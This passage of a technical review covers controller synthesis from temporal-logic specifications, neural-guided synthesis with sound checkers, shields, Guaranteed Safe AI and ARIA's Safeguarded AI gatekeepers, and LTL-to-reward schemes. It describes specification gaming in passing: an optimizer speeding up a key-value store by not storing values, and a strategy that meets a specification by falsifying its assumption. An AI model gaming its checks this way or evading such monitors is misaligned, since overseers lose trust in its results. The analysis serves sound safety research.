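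| Acts under a shield | A model of everything that affects safety | Lost performance | Safety against every behaviour in the model |
| Acts alone with a certificate | The dynamics, with limits on disturbances | A failed check, or a violation if the builder skips the check | Holds against every behaviour in the model |

With a probabilistic model, the last three can also support a claim of probability at least p.

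Delgado and colleagues put their network in the first of these places. The network guides an exact algorithm that needs a complete model of the plant, because the algorithm computes the winning region from the plant's possible moves.

In the second arrangement, the network writes a whole controller and a checker accepts or rejects it. *NeuroSynt* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) does this for LTL synthesis. A transformer with about 15 million weights reads the formula and writes a circuit. A model checker, a program that covers every possible run of a finite system, then checks the circuit against the formula. The network alone found correct circuits for 374 of 1,075 problems from the annual synthesis competition. The conventional solvers in the comparison together solved 945, and the network added 20 that none of them could solve within an hour. Most of these 20 were arbiter problems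 that were unrealizable because of an added requirement for two simultaneous grants. For an unrealizable formula, the network writes a winning strategy for the environment, which the model checker can also verify.

A shielded network chooses actions while the system is running, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation. The model only has to cover what affects safety. For the roof robot, that means the four places and how far a gust can push it, but not what the work is worth. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a related design for physical systems, in which a single guarantee covers the combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

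In the fourth arrangement nothing overrides the network, and the guarantee comes from a certificate, a function over states whose properties prove that the system meets its specification. Ammann expects learned certificates to help with plants such as power grids, because a certificate is far easier to check than to find. Checking it still requires analyzing the network's weights. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real program. This is a strong objection to certifying a large language model, but many networks that control physical plants are thousands of times smaller.

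### Why a bad network cannot produce a wrong controller

Let M be the model of the plant, φ the specification and c a candidate controller. A checker is sound if it accepts c only when every run of M under c satisfies φ. Suppose that a system releases a controller only after a sound checker has accepted it. Then every released controller is correct:

1. The system has released c, so the checker accepted c.
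2. The checker is sound, so every run of M under c satisfies φ.

The argument requires no assumptions about the network, so it holds even if the network is badly trained, guesses at random, or has been trained to make convincing mistakes.

On the roof, a candidate is a rule for the robot and a set W of places where the rule should keep it. The checker tests whether W contains the starting place, whether W excludes "over the edge", and whether a robot following the rule stays inside W under every wind behaviour. Suppose a network proposes "always work at the site" with W containing only the site. The checker rejects this candidate because one gust moves the robot onto the ice, which is outside W. Adding the ice to W doesn't help, because the next gust takes the robot over the edge. The checker accepts "go to the shelter and stay there" with W containing the site and the shelter.

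Guidance needs a slightly different argument, because the network never produces a finished candidate. An exact algorithm marks positions as winning or losing, and it adds a mark only when that mark follows from the existing marks and the rules of the game. If all marks are correct before a step, they are still correct after it. The network only chooses which of the permitted steps comes next, so the marks are correct whatever order it chooses.

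A programmer can easily break these arguments by accident. For example, if the search discards moves that the network rates poorly and then reports that no controller exists, the report may be false. The checker also has to examine the controller that will run. NeuroSynt requires the network's circuits to pass a model checker but accepts its conventional solver's answers unchecked, so users have to trust that solver as well.

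The arrangement is useful because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Checking a finite controller against an LTL formula takes memory polynomial in the input size, whereas synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. In NeuroSynt, a check took 0.35 seconds on average. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program that checks formal proofs needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people who understand that program can trust a proof without understanding the proof itself.

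### Soundness and completeness

A system can be sound but useless, for example if its checker rejects everything. Completeness is the separate property that the system eventually answers every problem, either with a controller or with a proof that none exists. The network in NeuroSynt fails on about 65% of the competition problems, so Cosler and colleagues make the system complete by running a conventional solver in parallel.

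A guided search of a finite graph is complete if it never permanently drops a step, because it will eventually examine the whole graph. An infinite graph also requires a rule that prevents the network from postponing a step forever. In practice every search has a time limit, so a bad network can make it time out on a problem that the algorithm would otherwise have solved. A failed search for a certificate is also inconclusive, because the controller may still be safe.

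### What the proof leaves out

The model M and the requirement φ are both human descriptions, and the proof covers nothing outside them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the real environment and its model. The evaluation gap consists of violations of the written requirements that can occur in the model but that the checking procedure misses. A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap.

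In their main example, a program optimized a key-value store (a database that saves values under names) and made it about six times faster by not saving the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the optimized store kept a single starting number and recomputed them on request. It passed every test. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever a client supplies (a requirement gap), and real clients don't send predictable values (a model gap). An optimizer that proposes thousands of candidates to a checker is likely to find such gaps, even if the checker is sound.

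Assumptions about the environment create a similar loophole. A specification with an assumption A and a guarantee G has the form A → G, and a controller can meet it by making A false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a small maze. The controlled robot must keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the controlled robot eventually parks permanently in one of the other robot's corners. This makes the assumption false, so the specification is met even though the controlled robot no longer visits its own two corners. The paper adds the requirement that the environment always remain able to fulfil its assumption. Its algorithm rules out the parking strategy and has the same asymptotic complexity as the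 usual one.

An assumption can also be false. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* gives the example of an arbiter that must not grant the bus while a client is cancelling. The specification is unrealizable because a client could cancel forever, so the engineer has to assume that cancelling eventually stops. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may choose such assumptions to make synthesis succeed rather than to describe the real environment.

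*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) gives some evidence of where verified systems fail. It reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results, in three programs with machine-checked proofs. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. The search took more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, so the proofs worked as intended and the remaining risk was in their assumptions.

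Sometimes a builder can close the gaps completely, as with an 8-bit adder. The requirement is that the output equals (x + y) mod 256, and the model consists of all 65,536 input pairs and the rules of Boolean logic. As Krentsel and colleagues point out, this covers only that property. Timing, heat and power consumption would each need their own requirements and a larger model.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

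Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose applying this approach to advanced AI in general. A "guaranteed safe" system has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2. Level 8 requires a known bound on how much of the state space remains unexamined, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure.

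Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can build the first two components. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified its onboard software, but not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

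Guarantees are harder still to establish in biology. Some advocates of formal verification want DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot produce anything harmful. Dickson replies that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to confirm that the machine they received is the one the proof describes. Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone must still show that a world model matches reality, and would rather analyse specific threats directly. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) adds that a policy can pass verification and still be catastrophic if the whole class of models under consideration is wrong.

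Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct but weakens quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.0001, it is 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε.

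They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This seems the weakest of the three replies, because a planner needs to predict only one course of action that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do, using a model that people can audit.

The remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. A monitor can then check those assumptions against observations while the system runs and switch to a backup if one fails. But this doesn't settle Hatfield-Dodds's question of whether the modelling is worth the effort.

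Narrower goals avoid much of the dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesizers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This doesn't require a simulation of the human body, but it gives no protection against pathogens missing from the list. Where people are part of the environment, the model can allow a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, just as the roof game allows any wind. A larger set makes the assumption safer, but also makes it more likely that no controller can meet the guarantee. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such world models among its research areas and calls them "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning them from experience with a measured error, but this is still a research programme, not a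 working method.

The largest test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the £59 million programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It aimed to show that frontier AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that the programme had cancelled its machine-learning strand because general-purpose models were improving so fast that specialised ones seemed unnecessary. The strand's £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who has since become director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

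As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continues and energy grids remain a long-term goal. It attributes the change to the pace of AI and the urgency of cyber defence, not to the critics' arguments. The new focus still fits those arguments, because a program's code is already a formal object and the builder has to model much less of the world. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

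## Turning a temporal-logic specification into a reward

Exact synthesis needs a complete model of the plant, but many builders have only a simulator or the machine itself, which they can run, observe and reset without knowing the transition probabilities. Q-learning works under these conditions as long as someone supplies a reward. Several research groups therefore compute the reward from an LTL formula and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. They want the policy that earns the most reward to be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

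The usual method translates the formula into an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the plant, and rewards the learner when the automaton makes an accepting transition. Setting the rewards is the hard part, because the formula concerns the whole infinite run, while a discounted return depends mainly on the run's early steps.

### An automaton that guesses once

The two-state automaton for G(r → F g) is deterministic, meaning that in each state, each input leads to exactly one next state. Some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton, such as F G h, which requires a robot to be at home from some point on. If a deterministic automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy F G h, it would reach an accepting state whenever the robot stayed at home long enough. The robot could then step outside, go home until the automaton reached an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The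 automaton would visit accepting states infinitely often and accept the run, although the robot keeps leaving home.

Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula, but their acceptance condition is harder to turn into a reward. The condition is a list of pairs (B, G), and a run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions in G infinitely often and transitions in B only finitely often. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues proposed a separate reward function for each pair, with a bonus for G and a penalty for B. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can fail.

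In one example, a robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. The two neighbouring cells are good and the opposite corner is forbidden. "Rest" keeps the robot where it is, and "go" takes it to one of the two adjacent cells at random. The robot must avoid the forbidden cell and eventually stay in one good cell forever. It can do this with certainty by going once and then resting. But each Rabin pair covers only one of the good cells, so a learner rewarded by a single pair will leave the other good cell and risk entering the forbidden one. If both directions are equally likely, the learner satisfies the formula with probability 2/3.

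Hahn and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) instead, as does *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). An LDBA has two parts. The second part is deterministic and contains all the accepting transitions, and a run that enters it never leaves. For F G h, the first part is a single state that loops on every input. At any step the automaton may jump to the second part, where it repeats an accepting loop as long as the robot is at home. If the robot leaves home, the automaton enters a trap state.

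By jumping, the learner guesses that the robot will stay at home from now on. Each possible jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the plant's. Other nondeterministic automata may require choices that depend on future events, which no controller can observe. Even among LDBAs, only some constructions preserve the maximum probability of satisfying the formula, so a builder has to check which translation a tool uses.

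The translation can produce a very large automaton. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) states that the size of the LDBA is exponential in the length of the formula for one fragment of LTL, and that for the rest it is nearly as large as a Rabin automaton, and therefore doubly exponential in the worst case.

The learner works with pairs (s, q) of a plant state and an automaton state. It updates q at each step by checking which propositions are true, so it doesn't need to build the product of the plant and the automaton in advance. With 100 plant states and five automaton states, the Q-table has at most 500 rows.

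The product also reduces the objective to a reachability problem. An end component is a set of states and actions within which a controller can stay forever and get from any state to any other. If it contains an accepting transition, a controller that stays inside and keeps trying every action in the set will take that transition infinitely often with probability 1. Every run settles in some end component with probability 1, so the maximum probability of satisfying the formula equals the maximum probability of reaching an end component with an accepting transition. A learner without a model cannot compute the end components, so it needs rewards that lead it to such a component.

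### Three reward schemes

The obvious reward, 1 for every accepting transition, can favor the worse policy. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, a cautious policy is certain to accept at every tenth step, while a risky policy either accepts at every step or never accepts, each with probability 0.5. The cautious policy is better because it satisfies the formula with certainty, but at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 its expected return is about 10.5 and the risky policy's is 50. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help, because the ratio of the returns then approaches one to five.

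Hasanbeig and colleagues refine this kind of reward for formulas with several recurring goals. If a robot must keep visiting two rooms, the automaton has one accepting set of states for each room. The scheme keeps a list of sets the robot still has to visit, gives a fixed reward r when the robot enters one of them, and takes that set off the list. When the list is empty, the scheme refills it. A robot that stays in one room soon stops receiving rewards. Because the reward depends on the list, the automaton's state must determine the list for the problem to remain Markov. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that it does for their automata. A builder who uses another translation from formulas to automata can add the list to the learner's state instead.

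For a finite plant, they prove that Q-learning converges to a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. The proof assumes a suitable discount. One option is to discount by η after a reward and not at all otherwise, so that an accepting run earns r + ηr + η²r + …, or r/(1 − η), however long the gaps between rewards are. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that with an ordinary constant discount below 1, a fixed reward does not always produce the right policy. The definitions are also worth checking, because one theorem in Hasanbeig and colleagues' paper counts a policy as satisfying a formula if it does so with any probability above zero.

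Hahn and colleagues add a final state t to the product. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ and continues as normal with probability ζ. The learner maximizes the probability of reaching t, without discounting. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, because the chance of taking k of them without moving to t is ζᵏ, which tends to 0. This ranks the two policies compared above correctly, giving the cautious one a value of 1 and the risky one 0.5.

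The scheme can still overestimate the value of a policy that takes some accepting transitions before failing. If a route that is certain to fail has 20 of them, its value is 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.88 for ζ = 0.9, 0.18 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 for ζ = 0.9999. In general, the error is at most (1 − ζ)·f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in an end component. Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. If (1 − ζ)·f is smaller than δ for every policy, a policy that is optimal for the learner's reward also maximizes the satisfaction probability. Both f and δ depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so the theorem establishes that a sufficient ζ exists but doesn't give its value.

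If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ works in theory, but a learner may still fail to distinguish the values of different choices. Hahn and colleagues tested a plant with two routes. One has many accepting transitions but ends badly, and the other has none until it reaches a good end. They ran 20,000 episodes of 80 steps for each value of ζ. With small ζ, Q-learning assigned the routes equal values and chose between them at random, so it satisfied the formula half the time. Above a certain ζ, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. A very large ζ makes rewards rare, because the learner passes through an average of 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions before it receives one, or 10,000 for ζ = 0.9999.

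The method was also run on 21 small models, each with 3 to 122 plant states. A model checker with full access to each model confirmed the learned satisfaction probabilities.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar effect from two discount factors. As Alur and colleagues describe the scheme, an accepting state pays 1 − γ₁ and discounts the future by γ₁. All other states pay nothing and discount by γ₂, which is closer to 1. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.99999, a run that accepts at every tenth step is worth

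0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99999⁹) ≈ 0.991

and the risky policy is worth 0.5, so the learner prefers the cautious one. If γ₂ were also 0.99, the cautious policy would be worth only 0.105. Here too, the discounts must exceed a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

Setting γ₂ = 1 would remove the penalty for long gaps, and the value would then equal the probability of reaching t in the scheme of Hahn and colleagues with ζ = γ₁. But the Bellman equation would no longer have a unique solution. For a state that only loops back to itself without a reward, the equation becomes V = V, which any value satisfies, although the correct value is 0. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*. A table that starts at zero keeps the correct value in such a state, but a neural network starts with arbitrary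 estimates and may never correct them.

| Scheme | Reward | Needed for the optimal policy to be the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | r for each accepting set still on the list | A finite plant and a suitable discount, such as one that applies only after rewards |
| Hahn and colleagues | 1 for reaching t | A finite plant and ζ above an unknown threshold |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | 1 − γ₁ at accepting states | A finite plant and discounts above an unknown threshold |

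All three also need the usual conditions for Q-learning, including that the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

### What a neural network takes away

These convergence results apply to tabular learning. Hasanbeig and colleagues also train a neural network for plants with continuous states, such as a drone's position, and report experiments in which it finds policies that satisfy the specification. They give no theorem for this case, and their method's certificate, a calculated probability of satisfaction, is available only for finite plants.

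The reward schemes also require discount factors very close to 1, where a network is least reliable. Each pass of the Bellman equation multiplies the error by the discount factor, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 230 passes at 0.99 and about 230,000 at 0.99999. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) add in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that, over long horizons, the values of good and bad actions can become so close that a network cannot distinguish them.

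In the second and third schemes, every true value is between 0 and 1, so an estimate of 1.3 is wrong. An estimate of 0.97 may be wrong too, and a builder shouldn't report it as the probability that the controller meets its specification. A model checker can compute that probability if the builder has a model of the plant and the policy is simple enough to analyze. A builder who has only a simulator still has to rely on testing finite runs.

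### Reward machines

An automaton that assigns rewards is useful even without an LTL formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced these automata, called reward machines, in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a rule that updates its state after each step of the plant, and a rule that sets the reward from its state and the step. Q-learning then runs on pairs of plant state and machine state.

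*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case in which this memory is necessary. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose the reward depends only on the car's current step, and the learner maximizes the long-run average. A car that visits once and then drives around forever has the same average as a car that never visits, because both end up repeating the same step, so no such reward can distinguish them. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step in the one-visit state.

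The designer of a reward machine has to choose the rewards so that the best policy is the intended one, because the machine by itself doesn't guarantee anything about the specification.

### Why no fixed discount is safe

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. Action A reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently. Action B takes a detour and always arrives after 20 steps. Under the specification F goal, B is the right choice because it satisfies the specification with probability 1, while A does so with probability 0.9.

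A reward of 1 that arrives at step k has a discounted value of γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, A is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and B is worth 0.99²⁰, about 0.818. Maximizing discounted reward therefore favors A, the action that can fail. A larger reward at the goal doesn't change this ranking, because it multiplies both values by the same number.

B wins if γ²⁰ > 0.9γ, that is, if γ exceeds 0.9 to the power 1/19, or about 0.9945. A builder who knows this can choose 0.999, which is sufficient for detours of up to 106 steps, and 0.9999 is sufficient for up to 1,054. But for any discount fixed in advance, a long enough detour makes A win. The length required also depends on the gap between the two success probabilities. If A succeeded with probability 0.99, a detour of 12 steps would be enough for A to win at a discount of 0.999.

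The same problem can occur without a long detour. Let B be a door that opens with probability 0.001 at each step and leads straight to the goal. The robot eventually gets through with probability 1, after 1,000 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, B is worth 0.09, and A looks about ten times better. The builder would need to know how often the door opens before choosing a discount, but reinforcement learning was used because such probabilities are unknown.

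Alur and colleagues formalized this weakness as a theorem. They call a translation optimality-preserving if it meets two conditions. It must compute a reward from the states, actions, labels and specification, without using the transition probabilities, and every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the specification, whatever those probabilities are. They prove that no such translation to discounted rewards exists, even for reachability. The result also covers rewards that depend on the whole history.

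Their counterexample has four states. One action leads towards the goal, and the other leads to a waiting state. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the wait never ends and the first action always succeeds, the first action must earn more, by some margin ε.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now let the wait end eventually, but make it very likely to last longer than t steps. Let the first action fail with a tiny probability. The returns hardly change, so the first action still earns more.
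4. The second action now reaches the goal with probability 1 and the first does not, so the reward favours the wrong action.

The reward schemes of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. do not contradict this theorem, because they change the environment as well as the reward, and they work only when their parameters exceed a threshold that depends on the probabilities.

### No fixed number of samples is enough

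A different learning method might avoid discounted rewards, but it faces a second obstacle. For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms have a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, and the guarantee limits how many times the algorithm will output a policy outside that tolerance. The limit depends on the number of states and actions but not on the transition probabilities.

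Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for all safety specifications. For example, a machine might have two operating modes, one that never fails and one that fails with probability one in a million at each step. Over an infinite run, the second mode fails with probability 1. Yet 1,000 trial steps in that mode have a 99.9% chance of showing no failure, and a learner that sees identical data from both modes can only guess which one is safe. More steps would help in this case, but for any fixed number of steps, there is a failure rate small enough that the failure is likely to go undetected.

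Discounted rewards don't have this problem and are learnable, because a failure likely to happen a million steps from now has almost no effect on the return. For the same reason, they are a poor substitute for a safety specification.

At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved the corresponding result for LTL in general, that no PAC algorithm exists for an LTL objective unless the first N steps of a run, for some fixed N, always determine whether the run satisfies it. "The first grant comes within ten steps" meets that condition, but "there is always another grant" and "the robot never falls" do not.

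### Ways around the impossibility results

PAC learning becomes possible if the builder knows a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Suppose no possible event has a probability below 0.001. After about 3,000 trials of an action without a failure, the builder can then conclude with 95% confidence that this failure cannot happen. Without the bound, the builder could conclude only that the failure is rare. The bound is an assumption about the plant, and it may be hard to defend for a physical machine because nobody has measured the rarest faults.

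Average reward removes the problem of delay. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step after reaching the goal, a finite detour doesn't change its long-run average. In the example, B has an average of 1 and A has an expected average of 0.9, so the learner correctly prefers B, with no discount to tune. Alur and colleagues give a simple average-reward machine for reachability and safety. They also prove that no such machine works for G F b ("b happens infinitely often") in every environment if it can observe only which propositions are true. The machine may give a lower average reward to a run in which b is rare than to one in which b is frequent but can fail.

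Le and colleagues translated all of LTL into rewards by also giving the reward machine the plant's states and actions as input. The machine records every transition the learner has seen and uses this record to identify the accepting end components that seem to exist. For each state in these components, it selects one action, so that following the selected actions keeps the run inside the component and accepting. The reward is 1 per step while the learner follows these actions. If it deviates, the reward is 0 until the learner discovers a new transition. Only a run that settles in an accepting component can therefore keep an average reward of 1. An approximately optimal policy for this reward is also approximately optimal for the formula.

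The memory requires many states, because 20 possible transitions form about a million sets that the machine might have seen. If the builder already knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

Le and colleagues learn under average reward by solving a series of discounted problems. Round k uses a discount of 1 − 1/k, an error tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many rounds fail, and every policy learned from some round on is optimal. In the example with A and B, the discount first becomes large enough at k = 181. A learner can't detect that it has passed this round unless it is given the length of the detour.

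Kazemi and colleagues make average-reward learning more practical for a smaller class of formulas. They cover absolute liveness specifications, which remain true whatever finite sequence of events comes first. These include "the robot keeps returning to its charger" but not "the robot never enters the trap." The learner works in one continuous run without resets, which suits a real machine better. The theory assumes that every state of the plant can be reached from every other, or a slightly weaker condition, so it doesn't cover accidents from which the robot can't recover.

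*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) avoids rewards completely. Its algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability and lowers the guess at each stage. In stage k, the guess, the error tolerance and the allowed failure probability are all 1/2ᵏ. The algorithm simulates the plant often enough for a PAC guarantee under that guess. It then estimates each transition probability, subtracting a margin for sampling error. For example, if an action succeeded in 900 of 1,000 trials, the 95% margin is about 0.043, which lowers the estimate from 0.9 to about 0.857. The algorithm uses these estimates to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal, and outputs a policy.

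In the example with A and B, the smallest transition probability is 0.1, the chance that A fails, and the gap between the two policies is also 0.1. The guess and the tolerance both fall below 0.1 at stage 4, where they are 0.0625. From stage 4 on, the algorithm chooses B at each stage k with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, and the chance that it chooses A at any of these stages is at most 1/8. With probability 1, the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes. Palasamudram and colleagues argue that the same approach extends to every LTL formula because LTL reduces to reachability on the product.

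This is a stronger result than convergence of the values alone, and it explains what the learning time depends on. But the stage at which mistakes end depends on quantities that the builder doesn't know, so the algorithm cannot detect when it has finished. Among these methods, only those with a known bound on the probabilities let a builder determine when to stop. Another approach replaces the reward sum with a worst-case value, which requires a different Bellman equation.

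### Deep agents and new formulas

Deep reinforcement learning can handle larger problems but gives up these guarantees. Some systems can also follow formulas they were not trained on. DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate (2024), trains one policy for many tasks. Given a new formula, it builds the LDBA and looks for paths to accepting cycles. It converts each path into a sequence of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid, then uses a value network to pick the sequence that seems most achievable. The policy carries out that sequence without further training. The automaton represents the formula exactly, but the value network and the policy can both be wrong, so the resulting behaviour may still violate the formula.

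*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton with a neural network, the predictor, which estimates from the history of a run the probability that the run will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses actions using the plant's state and the predictor's internal features, which take the place of the automaton's state.

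These features are provably sufficient if the predictor is accurate to within ε and any two automaton states differ in their probability of success by more than 4ε. The second condition is hard to meet early in training, when the policy almost always fails and every automaton state has a success probability near zero. After training, a simple classifier could recover the automaton's state from the features with 99.6% accuracy on the main robot task.

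In that task, a simulated four-legged robot has to keep visiting two landmarks, follow any visit to a third with a visit to a fourth, and avoid both a forbidden landmark and a moving robot. It earns a reward each time it completes the specification. Actor-Predictor averaged a reward of 0.0905, compared with 0.0724 for CyclER and 0.0566 for LCER, two methods that receive the automaton's state. CyclER's results varied by 0.0216 between runs, so the gap between it and Actor-Predictor is within the noise. Actor-Predictor learned the slowest because it had no intermediate rewards.

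The approach has a clearer advantage on tasks that no finite automaton can describe. In one grid world, the agent had to complete a first task n times and then a second task exactly n times, with higher rewards for larger n. CyclER needed an automaton, which had 137 states even with n capped at 15, and its average reward was 2. Actor-Predictor averaged 7.4, with four of its five runs reaching n = 9 and the fifth never getting beyond n = 1.

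Brozovich and colleagues also tested a change of formula. They trained the predictor on one robot task, froze it, and trained a new action network on another task with the same landmarks and an additional moving robot. The average reward was 0.098, compared with 0.108 when they trained everything from scratch. The predictor's features transferred fairly well, but the new formula still required training a new action network.

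Scores like these, from episodes of a few minutes, can make an agent look much closer to satisfying an LTL formula than it is. An agent with a small fixed chance of entering the forbidden landmark in each round will eventually enter it with probability 1, like the robot that keeps working on the icy roof.

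## Replacing the reward sum with a worst-case value

A policy that maximizes a sum of rewards can still violate its specification, as with the robot on the icy roof. *Towards Neural-Guided Program Synthesis for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) therefore uses a Q-network to estimate the worst outcome a run can have under any behavior of the environment, instead of a sum of rewards. The paper calls this method DQS, for Deep Q-learning for LTL Synthesis, and cites the successes of DQN and AlphaZero as its inspiration.

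DQS addresses the synthesis problem directly. The builder supplies an LTL formula and divides its signals into inputs and outputs. There is no simulator or reward, and the formula is the program's only source of information about the environment.

A run either satisfies the formula or violates it, so measuring how badly a run violates it requires a separate scale. DQS takes its scale from an exact method that Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced in *Bounded Synthesis* (2007).

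### Counting visits to rejecting states

Bounded synthesis starts by negating the formula and translating the negation into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. This automaton can have many runs on the same sequence, and it accepts the sequence if at least one run visits certain marked states infinitely often. Such a run means that the sequence violates the original formula. The sequence satisfies the original formula if every run visits the marked states only finitely often. With this acceptance condition, the automaton is called a universal co-Büchi automaton, and the marked states are called rejecting states.

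For the arbiter with two clients, the automaton has three states. One run stays in the start state forever. When client 1 makes a request that the controller doesn't grant at once, a new run branches off into a state "client 1 waiting". That run stays there until client 1 gets a grant, and then it ends. Client 2 has its own waiting state. Both waiting states are rejecting, so a client that waits forever produces a run with infinitely many visits to a rejecting state. Two grants at the same time violate the formula immediately.

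For each automaton state, a position in the game records the largest number of rejecting visits on any run now in that state, or a blank if no run is there. The largest of these numbers is the position's index. If client 1 has been waiting for three steps and client 2 isn't waiting, the index is 3. When client 1 gets its grant, the run with this count ends and the index returns to 0.

The system wins if it can keep the index below some fixed bound forever. The arbiter can keep it at 1 or less by alternating between the two clients, so that neither waits more than one step even if both request the bus at every step. It only has to avoid the position in which both clients are waiting, because it can serve only one of them and the other's count then rises to 2.

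The formula allows any finite number of rejecting visits, which for finite controllers is equivalent to requiring some fixed bound on the number of visits. Suppose a controller has ten states and the automaton has two rejecting states, which makes 20 combinations. If a run visited rejecting states 21 times, some combination would occur twice, and the environment could repeat the inputs between the two occurrences forever. The run would then visit rejecting states infinitely often, and the controller would be wrong. So a correct controller with ten states never allows more than 20 visits. Every realizable LTL specification has a finite controller, so some finite bound is sufficient.

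The bound that theory guarantees can be much larger than necessary. For the arbiter's automaton, Schewe and Finkbeiner's general formula gives 52,488, but a bound of 1 is enough. Exact tools therefore start with a small bound and raise it. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022) describes two that work this way, Party/Kid and sdf. For each bound, they solve a safety game by the usual backward computation. A loss at one bound doesn't rule out a win at the next, so both tools also search in parallel for a proof that the specification is unrealizable.

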